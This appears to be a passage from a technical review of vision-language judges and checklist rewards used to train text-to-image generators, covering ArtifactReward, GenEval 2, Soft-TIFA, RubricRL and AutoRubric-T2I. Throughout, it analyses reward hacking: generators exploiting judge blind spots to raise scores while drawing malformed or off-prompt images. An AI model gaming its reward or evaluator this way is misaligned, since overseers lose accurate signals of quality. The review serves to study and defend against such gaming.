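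Under all four rewards, the images contained malformed objects, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as a shared blind spot of the rewards.

Their conclusion that the run shows "clear and pervasive reward hacking" needs some qualification, because the ORM-trained generator also improved on outside tests. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o grades the images, its prompt-consistency score rose from 0.242 to 0.321 and its realism score from 0.355 to 0.475. The measurements also don't show that training created the malformed objects. A separate artefact score, which Hong and colleagues tracked throughout, did not improve meaningfully under any of the rewards. That is consistent with a generator that already drew distorted objects and was not rewarded for stopping. By the definition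 used here, the ORM score was partly hacked, because it rose alongside some real improvement while an important aspect of quality did not improve meaningfully.

### What 149 ties mean

To find out why no reward discouraged the artefacts, Hong and colleagues used the 202 pairs of clean and malformed images mentioned in the first section. A judge got one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring it lower. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

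| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Added artefact question | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

ORM's accuracy is close to HPS's, but for a different reason. HPS always favoured one image, and it was the wrong one nearly half the time. ORM mostly missed malformed objects rather than favouring them, so it usually favoured neither image. When it did favour one, it was right in 39 of 53 cases.

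ORM's task was to judge whether an image matched its prompt, so it was usually right to give high scores to images with malformed objects. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", it gave both images a perfect score. If both show a table and a hat of the right materials, they match the prompt even if a table leg is warped. The malformed objects are therefore mainly due to a gap in what ORM was asked to check.

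Some of these cases are judge errors. If a racket is so misshapen that it no longer counts as a racket, the judge is wrong to answer yes. The same is true of some duplicates. For the prompt "a photo of a cow", Hong and colleagues found that training on ORM or the object detector frequently produced duplicated or distorted objects, and a second cow arguably breaks the prompt. A stronger judge might avoid these errors, but it would still be right to answer yes for the warped table.

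Splitting the prompt into separate questions would not have helped. Both images show a wooden table and a fabric hat, so the correct answer to every question about the objects and their materials would be yes for both. The results for Grounding DINO loosely support this. It checks for particular objects rather than judging the whole prompt, so it is the closest thing to a checklist in the experiment, and it tied on almost as many pairs as ORM.

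### One question about artefacts

The last row of the table is ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model, the question about unrealistic artefacts from the first section. They started with a plain one-sentence question and had a program improve it. The program used images the model had misjudged to propose new wordings, and kept those that best separated clean from malformed images. The final version names typical faults, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

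They tuned the wording on about 200 labelled images and do not report a separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high. The better evidence comes from training, where they added the question to each of the four rewards and also to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that already combines four rewards, including HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM. The table gives results for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The faithfulness scores come from EvalAlign, a benchmark in which another vision-language model grades how well images match reality and the prompt.

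| Training reward | Consistency (WISE) | Realism (WISE) | Faithfulness (EvalAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original generator | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.764 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.756 |
| ORM and artefact question | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.914 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.769 |
| T2I-R1 and artefact question | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.902 |

Hong and colleagues report faithfulness scores between 0.756 and 0.784 for all five reward settings without the artefact question, hardly different from the original generator. Adding the question raised the scores to between 0.876 and 0.930. T2I-R1's four rewards did no better on this measure than a single reward, because none of the four covers artefacts. This suggests that the choice of questions in a checklist matters more than their number. If a checklist already has thirty questions about the prompt, adding one about something outside the prompt may help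 much more than adding another about the prompt.

Some scores fell slightly when the artefact question was added. For the generator trained on HPS, the aesthetic score on WISE dropped from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, which many people would count as an improvement. Models graded all of these benchmarks, so a human comparison would make the case stronger.

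The extra question can have such an effect because GRPO judges each image relative to the others in its group. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", ORM scored both the clean and the malformed image 1.0, so the generator would learn nothing from a group of these two images. On the artefact question, the clean image scored 0.75 and the malformed one 0.27. Adding these scores to ORM's would give the clean image an advantage of +1 and the malformed one −1.

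Adding the scores can still rank a malformed image above a clean one. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM scored the clean image 0.60 and the malformed one 1.0, while their scores on the artefact question were 0.79 and 0.44. The sums are 1.39 and 1.44, so the malformed image ranks first. Multiplying the scores gives 0.47 and 0.44, which puts the clean image narrowly ahead. A question about the fault therefore helps only if the aggregation rule gives its answer enough weight.

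The new question also becomes an optimisation target. Its wording is fixed during training, and the model that answers it makes mistakes. It gave the malformed image the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs, and harder optimisation would favour images like those.

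## GenEval 2: both kinds of judge on images from newer generators

Most of the human ratings cited so far cover images from generators released in 2024 or earlier. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared both kinds of judge on images from newer generators. They had found that GenEval, an older benchmark that many developers still used, no longer matched human judgments.

### A detector that took a toothbrush for a bird

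GenEval, released in 2023, has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of two backpacks". It judges images with a set of vision tools rather than with questions. An object detector trained on the photo collection COCO finds and counts the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and simple geometry determines whether one object is left of or above another. At release, its verdicts matched human judgement on 83% of images.

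Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 new human annotations for images from eight generators, ranging from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025). Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a GenEval score of 44.8 and a human score of 42.5. Gemini had a GenEval score of 75.4 and a human score of 93.1, a gap of 17.7 points on a benchmark where papers often report gains of only 2 or 3. The researchers call this benchmark drift, because the judge stays the same while the images change. In one case the detector labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO photos tend to appear in bathrooms and hands.

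On balance, the drift made GenEval too strict, but the 17.7-point gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't measure how many bad images also passed. A strict judge can distort training too, since rewards from this detector can push a generator towards imitating COCO photos.

### Three to ten atoms per prompt

GenEval 2 has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten. The shortest are phrases like "two metal toys", and one of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Templates combine the words almost at random, so many scenes are unusual.

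For half of the prompts, an annotator looked at each generator's image and ticked the atoms it got right. An image counts as correct only if every atom is ticked. Most images had a single annotator, because in a pilot on 200 examples three annotators all agreed 91% of the time.

Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right but 31.0% of whole prompts. It succeeded on 58% of the three-atom prompts and 4% of the ten-atom prompts. With an average of 6.5 atoms per prompt, these figures imply that its failed images averaged between one and two wrong atoms, so a judge mostly has to catch images that are almost correct.

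### Soft-TIFA

Soft-TIFA, which scored the bicycles and cows in the first section, combines TIFA's use of separate questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities. The templates that produce the prompts also produce the questions, which avoids the risk of a language model leaving out an atom. The questions don't depend on one another. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities to estimate the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean to estimate correctness for the whole prompt.

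### The same model behind every judge

To compare the judges with the human verdicts on whole prompts, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right image and one wrong image at random. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the right one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect judge 100%. Qwen3-VL answered the questions for every method, so the differences come from the questions and the scoring:

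| Method | Original prompts | Original and rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| VQAScore | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.2 | 94.5 |

For the rewritten prompts, GPT-4o expanded each prompt to as many as 110 words before image generation. The judges still compared the image with the short original.

The differences are small. The original prompts produced about 3,200 labelled images, of which roughly 500 were correct, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every method scored the same images, but VQAScore's 0.7-point lead over the arithmetic mean could still be chance.

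The rewritten prompts alone were a harder test, and this affected VQAScore more than Soft-TIFA. VQAScore fell to 90.5, while Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored 94.4. The longer prompts may have produced busier images that are harder to judge with one question. The rewriting test also left out Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which almost never got a whole prompt right and whose failures were probably easy to spot.

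AUROC can also overstate how useful a judge is for selection. The calculation appears to pool all the prompts, so a judge can raise its AUROC by giving low scores to images of long prompts, because those images are usually wrong. This doesn't help in best-of-n selection or GRPO, where the competing images share a prompt.

### Splitting, probabilities, coverage and the mean

Soft-TIFA differs from TIFA in three ways, and only the choice of mean is tested on its own. Both versions of Soft-TIFA use the same answers, and replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean added 1.4 points on the original prompts and 1.5 on the combined set.

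The arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA scored 1.6 and 1.4 points higher than TIFA, but it differs from TIFA in two ways. It uses probabilities instead of hard answers, and templates that cover every atom instead of questions written by a language model. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, isolated the effect of probabilities by scoring the same questions both ways with the newer model Qwen3.5-27B. Probabilities raised the correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench from 0.513 to 0.546, and the share of Winoground items solved from 48.5% to 64.8%. Some of Soft-TIFA's improvement over TIFA therefore probably comes from the probabilities, but how much comes from full coverage is unknown.

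Comparing VQAScore with Soft-TIFA best shows the effect of splitting the prompt, since both use probabilities. With an arithmetic mean, Soft-TIFA, which splits the prompt, did 0.7 points worse than VQAScore on the original prompts and 0.6 points better on the combined set. With a geometric mean, it did better on both, by 0.7 and 2.1 points. Splitting therefore clearly helped only when a single failure lowered the overall score heavily. The human labels may also favour this design, because the annotators filled in a checklist and one missing tick made an image wrong.

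The result also depends on which model answers the questions. With GPT-4o, the single-question method, VQAScore, had a higher AUROC (91.2) than Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean (90.6). However, Kamath and colleagues caution that it is unclear exactly which probabilities OpenAI's interface returns, and every figure for GPT-4o was below the best one for Qwen3-VL.

Results on other benchmarks are also uneven. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VisExMEM*, tested the same untuned models with whole captions and with decomposed ones. Decomposition raised the average over eight benchmarks by 3.6 to 5.1 points. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the score rose most on Winoground, from 28.2 to 49.0. It barely changed on GenAI-Bench, from 62.2 to 62.5, and fell by 1.6 points on another benchmark. The whole-caption prompt is a different baseline from VQAScore, which the paper lists separately.

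### Judges older than the images

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether question-based judges drift as GenEval did. They repeated the comparison with three generations of the same model family and calculated the AUROC for each generator separately. With VQAScore, agreement with humans was high for generators that predated the judge and got progressively lower for those that came after it. With Soft-TIFA and the geometric mean, the decline was smaller. The figures for all generators together show a related pattern:

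| Judge model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

Splitting the prompt added 6.0 points with the oldest judge model and 2.1 with the newest. A developer who has to use an old or small judge may therefore gain more from splitting than one who can use a strong judge.

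As the first section mentioned, Kamath and colleagues tentatively explain these results by suggesting that unfamiliar images disturb answers about single atoms less than answers about whole prompts, at least until the shift becomes too large. This seems reasonable. A sheep in an odd setting is still easy to recognise, while the full flamingo prompt requires the judge to keep track of ten things in a scene unlike any it has seen. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly. Newer generators also make fewer gross errors, so their wrong images are harder to tell from right ones, and newer judges are stronger. The decline could therefore partly reflect an older judge's limited ability to spot near misses, whether or not the images look unfamiliar.

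The evidence for drift also comes mainly from two judges. All eight generators were released before Qwen3-VL, so the test can't show how well that model judges images from later generators.

### Unfamiliar images are not selected images

A judge that holds up better on newer images will not necessarily hold up better under optimisation, because nobody had selected these images to fool the judges. A new generator's images differ from older ones in many ways, and only some of those differences happen to raise a judge's score, whereas an optimiser selects specifically for differences that do.

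AUROC can also hide the errors that matter most for selection. Imagine two judges that both have an AUROC of 94.5%:

- The first gives 5.5% of right images a score below every wrong image, and makes no other mistakes.
- The second gives 5.5% of wrong images a score above every right image, and makes no other mistakes.

The first judge's errors do little harm in best-of-n selection, because another right image can win instead. The second judge overrates at least one of 100 independent wrong images with probability 1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and that image beats every right one. We can't tell from the published AUROC figures which of these judges Soft-TIFA or VQAScore resembles more.

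*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) comes closer to a test under optimisation. It turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks each image against the list, and edits or regenerates the image until it passes or the budget of 32 attempts runs out. This raised the geometric-mean Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.16 to 71.46. The search relied mainly on object detectors and similar tools and did not use the Soft-TIFA score, so the gain is unlikely to come only from quirks of Soft-TIFA's model. However, *EPIC* and Soft-TIFA check the same kinds of atom, so a fault that neither covers would go undetected.

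In Mun and colleagues' blinded human study, raters showed no statistically significant preference for the search's images over those from any of the four alternatives, including generating a single image, on either faithfulness or quality. The study used DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, on which the search raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 for single images to 0.896. Because the study didn't use GenEval 2, it can't show whether people would have noticed the much larger gain in Soft-TIFA on that benchmark.

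Training provides a clearer example of a coverage gap. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generators using feedback from a vision-language critic, which rewrote the prompt whenever an image failed. In one experiment they told the critic to add warm sunset light to every rewritten scene. One of the training methods they compared then produced sunset lighting in at least 82% of test images, yet the generator's Soft-TIFA score rose from 31.8 to 37.6. None of the Soft-TIFA questions covered lighting, so the judge could not penalise the sunsets directly. They did some indirect damage, since the score reached about 44.5 with the ordinary critic. Soft-TIFA was not the reward in this experiment, and the generator learned to add sunset light from the critic.

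The method proposed in the same work raised the Soft-TIFA score to 49.0, and the score from a second judge, built on a different model family, rose from 48.8 to 62.8. Because judges from two families agree, the improvement is less likely to be a product of one model's judging errors.

### Why 31.0 became 44.6

Soft-TIFA overrates whole prompts even without any selection. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which had the best human score, at 31.0, but a geometric-mean score of 44.6. Soft-TIFA overrated the other seven generators by 2.7 to 8.5 points.

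False yeses explain only part of this, and perhaps a small part. On individual atoms, Soft-TIFA's average for Gemini was 82.8, slightly below the human score of 84.4. Errors in both directions can cancel out in such an average, and on verbs such as "chasing" the judge was far too strict, giving the four newest generators an average of 31.4 where humans gave 65.0. But the geometric mean also overrates near misses by design. Suppose one atom is wrong, the judge gives its expected answer a probability of only 0.001, and every other answer has a probability of 1. The score is

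- 0.001^(1/3) = 0.10 for a prompt with three atoms
- 0.001^(1/10) = 0.50 for a prompt with ten atoms.

A human would give both images zero. The judge has noticed the error in each case, and the root then softens the penalty.

This matters when a search stops at a fixed score. Xu and colleagues, for example, accept the first image that reaches 0.8. With ten atoms, an image can reach 0.8 if nine answers are certain and the tenth has a probability of only 0.11. With three atoms, no answer could have a probability below 0.51. Setting a minimum probability for every atom would avoid the problem.

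### Prompts that no template wrote

People rarely write templated prompts like those in GenEval 2. For a request such as a lonely lighthouse in bad weather, a language model has to write the questions and may miss something. Mun and colleagues had another model check whether their lists of requirements were complete. The lists passed for 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts. The rest omitted requirements or attached them to the wrong object.

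Ramos and colleagues compared the methods on sets of more varied prompts, again with Qwen3.5-27B behind all of them. They adapted Soft-TIFA by applying its arithmetic mean to yes/no questions that a language model wrote, and did not report the geometric mean. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
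| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

VQAScore beat both older decomposed judges on two of the three sets, by a wide margin on GenAI-Bench. Soft-TIFA's lead on GenEval 2 therefore does not necessarily extend to prompts written without templates, at least with an arithmetic mean.

One reason is that this version of Soft-TIFA always treats yes as the right answer. For "a street with no cars", a natural question is "Are there any cars?", and the right answer is no. On a multiple-choice test of captions with negation, this version was right 19.1% of the time, which is below chance, while VQAScore was right 84.7% of the time. Used as a training reward, such a question would encourage the generator to draw the cars that the prompt rules out. GenEval 2 has no prompts with negation, so it could not reveal this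 fault.

DEPICT, the judge that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and rewards agreement between the two answers. This raised accuracy on the negation test to 88.3%. The final score averages the checklist score with the score from VQAScore's single question. This combined score had the highest correlation on all three sets, although its lead over the best older method was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. The two parts disagreed on 19% of image pairs there, and each was sometimes right when the other was wrong. It is still unknown how well the combination would hold up if someone trained a generator against it.

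Figurative language causes a different problem. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested five generators on 40 figurative prompts, using a TIFA-like checklist and a second score that accounts for the role each element plays in the figure of speech. Among the many images that got full or nearly full marks on the checklist, the second scores varied widely. For example, if someone asks for a runner as fast as a cheetah, a checklist may include "Is there a cheetah?", and an image with a real cheetah beside the runner would pass.

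## RubricRL and AutoRubric-T2I: lists of criteria as a training reward

The GenEval 2 results show how well judges grade images that weren't selected to fool them. RubricRL and AutoRubric-T2I use decomposed judges for a harder task, providing checklist rewards to train image generators. In RubricRL, a language model writes new criteria for each prompt. AutoRubric-T2I learns roughly twenty rules from human choices between images and applies them to every prompt. Both checklists produced better generators than the other rewards tested in the same papers, but neither paper compared its checklist with a single overall question put to the same judge model.

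### Ten criteria, each marked 0 or 1

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini, which accepts both text and images, to write the criteria and mark the images. The model receives the prompt and eight aspects to consider: lettering, counts, attributes, actions, positions, coherence of the scene, aesthetic quality and style. It then writes up to ten criteria that fit the prompt. Feng and colleagues repeat this several times with the aspects in a different order, pool the criteria, and have o4-mini pick the ten most important.

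To mark an image, o4-mini sees the picture, the whole prompt and one criterion. It answers 1 if the image fully satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of the ten marks:

R = (1/10) · Σᵢ yᵢ

One example in RubricRL is a white cat playing football with a brown dog in a striped jumper. The criteria include exactly one white cat, a clear navy-and-white pattern on the jumper, and a dog that is kicking or dribbling a ball. The last criterion asks for a sharp, natural-looking image without rendering artefacts. Unlike a Davidsonian list, a RubricRL checklist can therefore detect the melted bicycle wheels, although this fault lowers the score by only 0.1, the same as a wrong number of bicycles. The criteria do not depend on one another.

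### Four generators and six rival rewards

Feng and colleagues trained four generators. They used GRPO for the two that produce an image as a sequence of tokens, which are built on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5. They used a related method, DiffusionNFT, for Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, which start from noise.

They repeated the training with six other rewards, with all other settings unchanged. One was CLIPScore. HPSv2, UnifiedReward and LLaVA-Reward-Phi each return one score learned from human preferences. AR-GRPO and X-Omni combine several scores with fixed weights. In the table, "best rival" is whichever of the six did best for that generator and benchmark.

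| Generator | GenEval, before | GenEval, best rival | GenEval, RubricRL | DPG-Bench, before | DPG-Bench, best rival | DPG-Bench, RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

RubricRL came first every time, by 3 to 6 points on GenEval but only about 1 point or less on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts. The checklist also had an advantage on these tests, because the instructions for choosing its ten criteria name both benchmarks and reserve six or seven places for the kinds of requirement that GenEval checks. This makes GenEval a less independent test of the reward, though it isn't cheating, since the training prompts came from elsewhere.

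Feng and colleagues also generated images for 100 prompts with each of the trained models and asked users to pick the best image. Users chose RubricRL's images most often, which is better evidence than the benchmark scores that the generator had not merely learned to get high scores from o4-mini.

### A strong judge and a long list

The advantage depends heavily on using o4-mini as the judge. When Feng and colleagues trained Phi3 with o4-mini, it scored 84.7 on GenEval. With open Qwen2.5-VL judges, it scored 79.1 using the 3-billion-parameter model, 79.6 using the 7-billion and 81.2 using the 32-billion. With the 7-billion judge, the checklist did worse than five of the six rival rewards, including CLIPScore at 80.9. Splitting the prompt was therefore not enough to beat the rivals, and much of the lead in the main table may come from the better judge model.

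The number of criteria also affected the GenEval score, which was 78.7 with four criteria, 83.3 with eight, 84.7 with ten and 84.3 with twelve. Four criteria leave much of a long prompt unchecked, so this result supports covering the whole prompt. It doesn't show that many questions are better than one, because a single question about the whole prompt also covers everything in it.

Pass-or-fail marks worked better than finer-grained ones, scoring 84.7 against 81.7, with the largest difference on prompts that gave different colours to different objects. On fixed images, probabilities usually make a judge more accurate, as the comparisons on Winoground and GenAI-Bench showed. In training, however, a finer scale also rewards small improvements that never fix the fault. Feng and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail decisions are more effective at teaching strict requirements such as counts.

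### When selection improved counting and training did not

Feng and colleagues checked their judge on fixed images. Ten annotators reviewed 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts and found 98.1% consistent with the prompt, while 0.95% contained invented requirements. Human judgements matched o4-mini's marks in 94.8% of cases. With ten criteria per image, that is about one disagreement for every two images, and each one shifts the reward as much as a real fault does. The 94.8% figure doesn't separate false yeses from false noes.

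The researchers did see o4-mini miscount in images with surplus poles near traffic lights, intertwined bicycles or overlapping zebras, mainly when a weak generator had drawn them. They use this to explain why RubricRL failed to improve counting in Qwen2.5, the smallest of the four generators. Its GenEval counting score was 25.0 before training and 24.7 after.

That explanation seems incomplete in light of another of their experiments. They produced eight images per prompt with the original Qwen2.5 generator and kept the four that scored highest on the checklist, which raised the counting score from 25.0 to 37.5. The same judge could therefore distinguish good counts from bad ones well enough to help with selection, even on the weak generator's images. For Phi3, selection and training gave similar counting scores, 60.0 and 61.3.

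Training may have pushed Qwen2.5 towards images that o4-mini miscounts, which would be reward hacking. Alternatively, the generator may have been too small to learn counting from this reward. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing o4-mini's counts with human counts throughout training, but Feng and colleagues studied human preferences only for the finished generators.

They also blame miscounting by o4-mini for a fall in the DPG-Bench category "Other", from 84.3 to 68.0 for the same generator. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the score fell to 67.6 when the reward was CLIPScore, which doesn't use o4-mini.

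### AutoRubric-T2I: rules learned from 256 choices

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) starts from human choices rather than from the prompt. It uses 256 pairs of images from the data behind one of two preference rewards, HPSv3 or PickScore. For each pair, Gemini-3-Flash is given the prompt, both images and the human choice, and generates an explanation of why a person might have preferred the winner. It then extracts general rules from the explanations and merges duplicates.

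A vision-language model next checks both images in every pair against every rule. The score pⱼ is the probability that it answers "Yes" to rule j. If wⱼ is the weight of that rule, the reward for an image is

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ.

The weights come from logistic regression, which fits the probability that a person prefers image A to image B:

P(A preferred) = σ( Σⱼ wⱼ · (pⱼ(A) − pⱼ(B)) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

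Suppose two rules have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Image A scores 0.9 and 0.4 on them, and image B scores 0.7 and 0.9. The rewards are 1.55 and 1.50, so A is slightly ahead despite doing much worse on the second rule. The model gives A a 51% chance of being preferred.

If zᵢ is 1 when the person chose A in pair i and −1 when the person chose B, and Δᵢⱼ is A's score minus B's on rule j, the regression minimises

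Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼ · Δᵢⱼ)) + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first sum is large when the weights predict the wrong choices. The second is the l1 penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the size of each rule's weight. A rule that improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Kao and colleagues keep at most 20 rules, all with positive weights, so satisfying a rule can never lower the reward.

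The procedure then finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly. Gemini-3-Flash examines 16 of them and proposes new rules to cover what the current ones missed, and the regression runs again on the enlarged list. After ten rounds, Kao and colleagues use the set of rules that best predicted human choices on separate validation pairs.

### The same judges with one mark and with rules

Kao and colleagues tested the rules on MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of generated images and expert preferences between them. They compared three ways of using the same judge model: giving each image one overall mark, choosing between the two images when shown together, and scoring each image with the learned rules.

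| Judge model | One mark, ties count as wrong | One mark, ties count as half | Direct choice | Rules from HPSv3 data | Rules from PickScore data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.4 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 36.6 | 62.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

The paper's text emphasises the rise from 26.5 to 62.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but most of this comes from breaking ties. The two figures for a single mark imply that the judge gave both images the same mark in 63% of pairs. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, as a coin toss would earn on average, the improvement is 4.5 points. The other two judges improve more, by 8.5 to 10.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 8.7 to 9.3 for Gemini-3-Flash.

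The overall mark in this comparison isn't VQAScore. So many ties suggest that the judge wrote down a mark from a coarse scale, whereas the rules use token probabilities, which rarely tie. Lin and colleagues had already found that using probabilities instead of written answers tripled a single question's score on Winoground. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the probabilities rather than the rules, and Kao and colleagues don't test the two changes separately. The rules were also learned from human preferences, while the overall mark was not.

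AutoRule, an earlier method that also extracts rules from explanations of human choices but weights them equally, is a better guide to the value of the rules themselves. Kao and colleagues adapted it from text to images. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 59.1 using HPSv3 data and 56.4 using PickScore data, on average no better than the single mark with ties counted as half. Selecting and refining the rules raised these scores to 62.5 and 62.4. Accuracy on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the individual steps of that improvement, mostly around 1 point each, are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the choice of rules mattered more than having many of them.

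### What a pruned list leaves open to an optimiser

Pruning removes some of the rules a generator could exploit. If a judge answers a rule almost at random, its answers won't predict human choices, so the regression will usually give the rule little or no weight. The generator then has little to gain from the judge's mistakes on that rule.

But the regression can give weight to a rule only if, in some of the 256 pairs, one image breaks the rule and the other doesn't. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash proposed a rule against writing the requested number into the picture, as Black and colleagues' generator did in its pictures of turtles. If none of the images had such lettering, they would all satisfy the rule, so it would predict nothing. The regression would give it no weight and it would be dropped, even though training could later make the fault common.

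The l1 penalty also tends to drop rules that duplicate others. A duplicate adds little when the images are fixed, but under optimisation a second, differently worded check on the same requirement can reject an image that wrongly passed the first. Because AutoRubric-T2I uses the same rules for every prompt, a trick that works against one rule may work thousands of times. RubricRL's criteria for counts and colours change with the prompt, but its criteria for aesthetic quality recur and could have the same weakness.

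The published rules for Qwen3-VL-8B show which qualities an optimiser might improve first. In the set learned from HPSv3 data, the heaviest rule concerns realistic and sophisticated lighting, with a weight of 1.52, or 14% of the total. Three rules that require the image to contain the requested objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, together about 6% of the total. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, explicitly puts composition and atmosphere ahead of accurate object counts when the image looks much better.

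These weights may describe the human choices well, but they are a poor safeguard for someone who wants four bicycles and three cows. If a generator could raise the probability on the lighting rule by 0.5 by using dramatic light, it would gain 0.76, more than the 0.62 it could lose in total on the three object rules. The actual trade depends on how far the judge's probabilities move, but the formula does not prevent a generator from sacrificing the correct objects for dramatic light.

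The judge's instructions may contain another loophole. The judge is told to answer "Yes" when a rule mentions specific elements that the prompt does not request, which keeps a rule about watercolours from affecting photographs. However, one rule forbids random artefacts and melting features, which prompts rarely mention either. A model that took the instruction literally would approve the melted wheels. It is unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B interprets it that way.

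### Training on rules instead of a preference score

For their training test, Kao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, with 24 images per prompt and Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They compared the learned rules with AutoRule and the two preference rewards. The table gives overall scores on two prompt-following benchmarks, each with short and long versions of its prompts.

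| Training reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, HPSv3 data | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, HPSv3 data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| AutoRule, PickScore data | 68.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
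| AutoRubric-T2I, PickScore data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The learned rules gave the best score in every column. Training with HPSv3 as the reward lowered both UniGenBench++ scores, while training with rules learned from the same source of human choices raised them. HPSv3 is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a different model judged images against the rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rules.

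Thirty graduate students then chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the original generator, and one each from versions trained with a preference reward, AutoRule and AutoRubric-T2I. The students chose AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40.7% to 48.9%. That is about right for 600 independent votes, but these votes all concern the same 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger, though the result is still well above chance.

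Kao and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, the generator added a person the prompt hadn't asked for, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The generator trained on rules kept to the requested objects. They also report that image quality visibly declined over successive stages of training under the preference rewards, while the scores rose.

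These examples are persuasive about HPSv3, but the paper lacks human ratings of a larger sample at each stage. Its training curves are weaker evidence, because the steady rise they show in the rule-based reward would also occur if the generator were exploiting it. Kao and colleagues point out that this reward varied less between images than HPSv3 did, and they take HPSv3's larger variation as a sign of noise. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so we can infer little about how reliable the signal is from the size of the variation alone.

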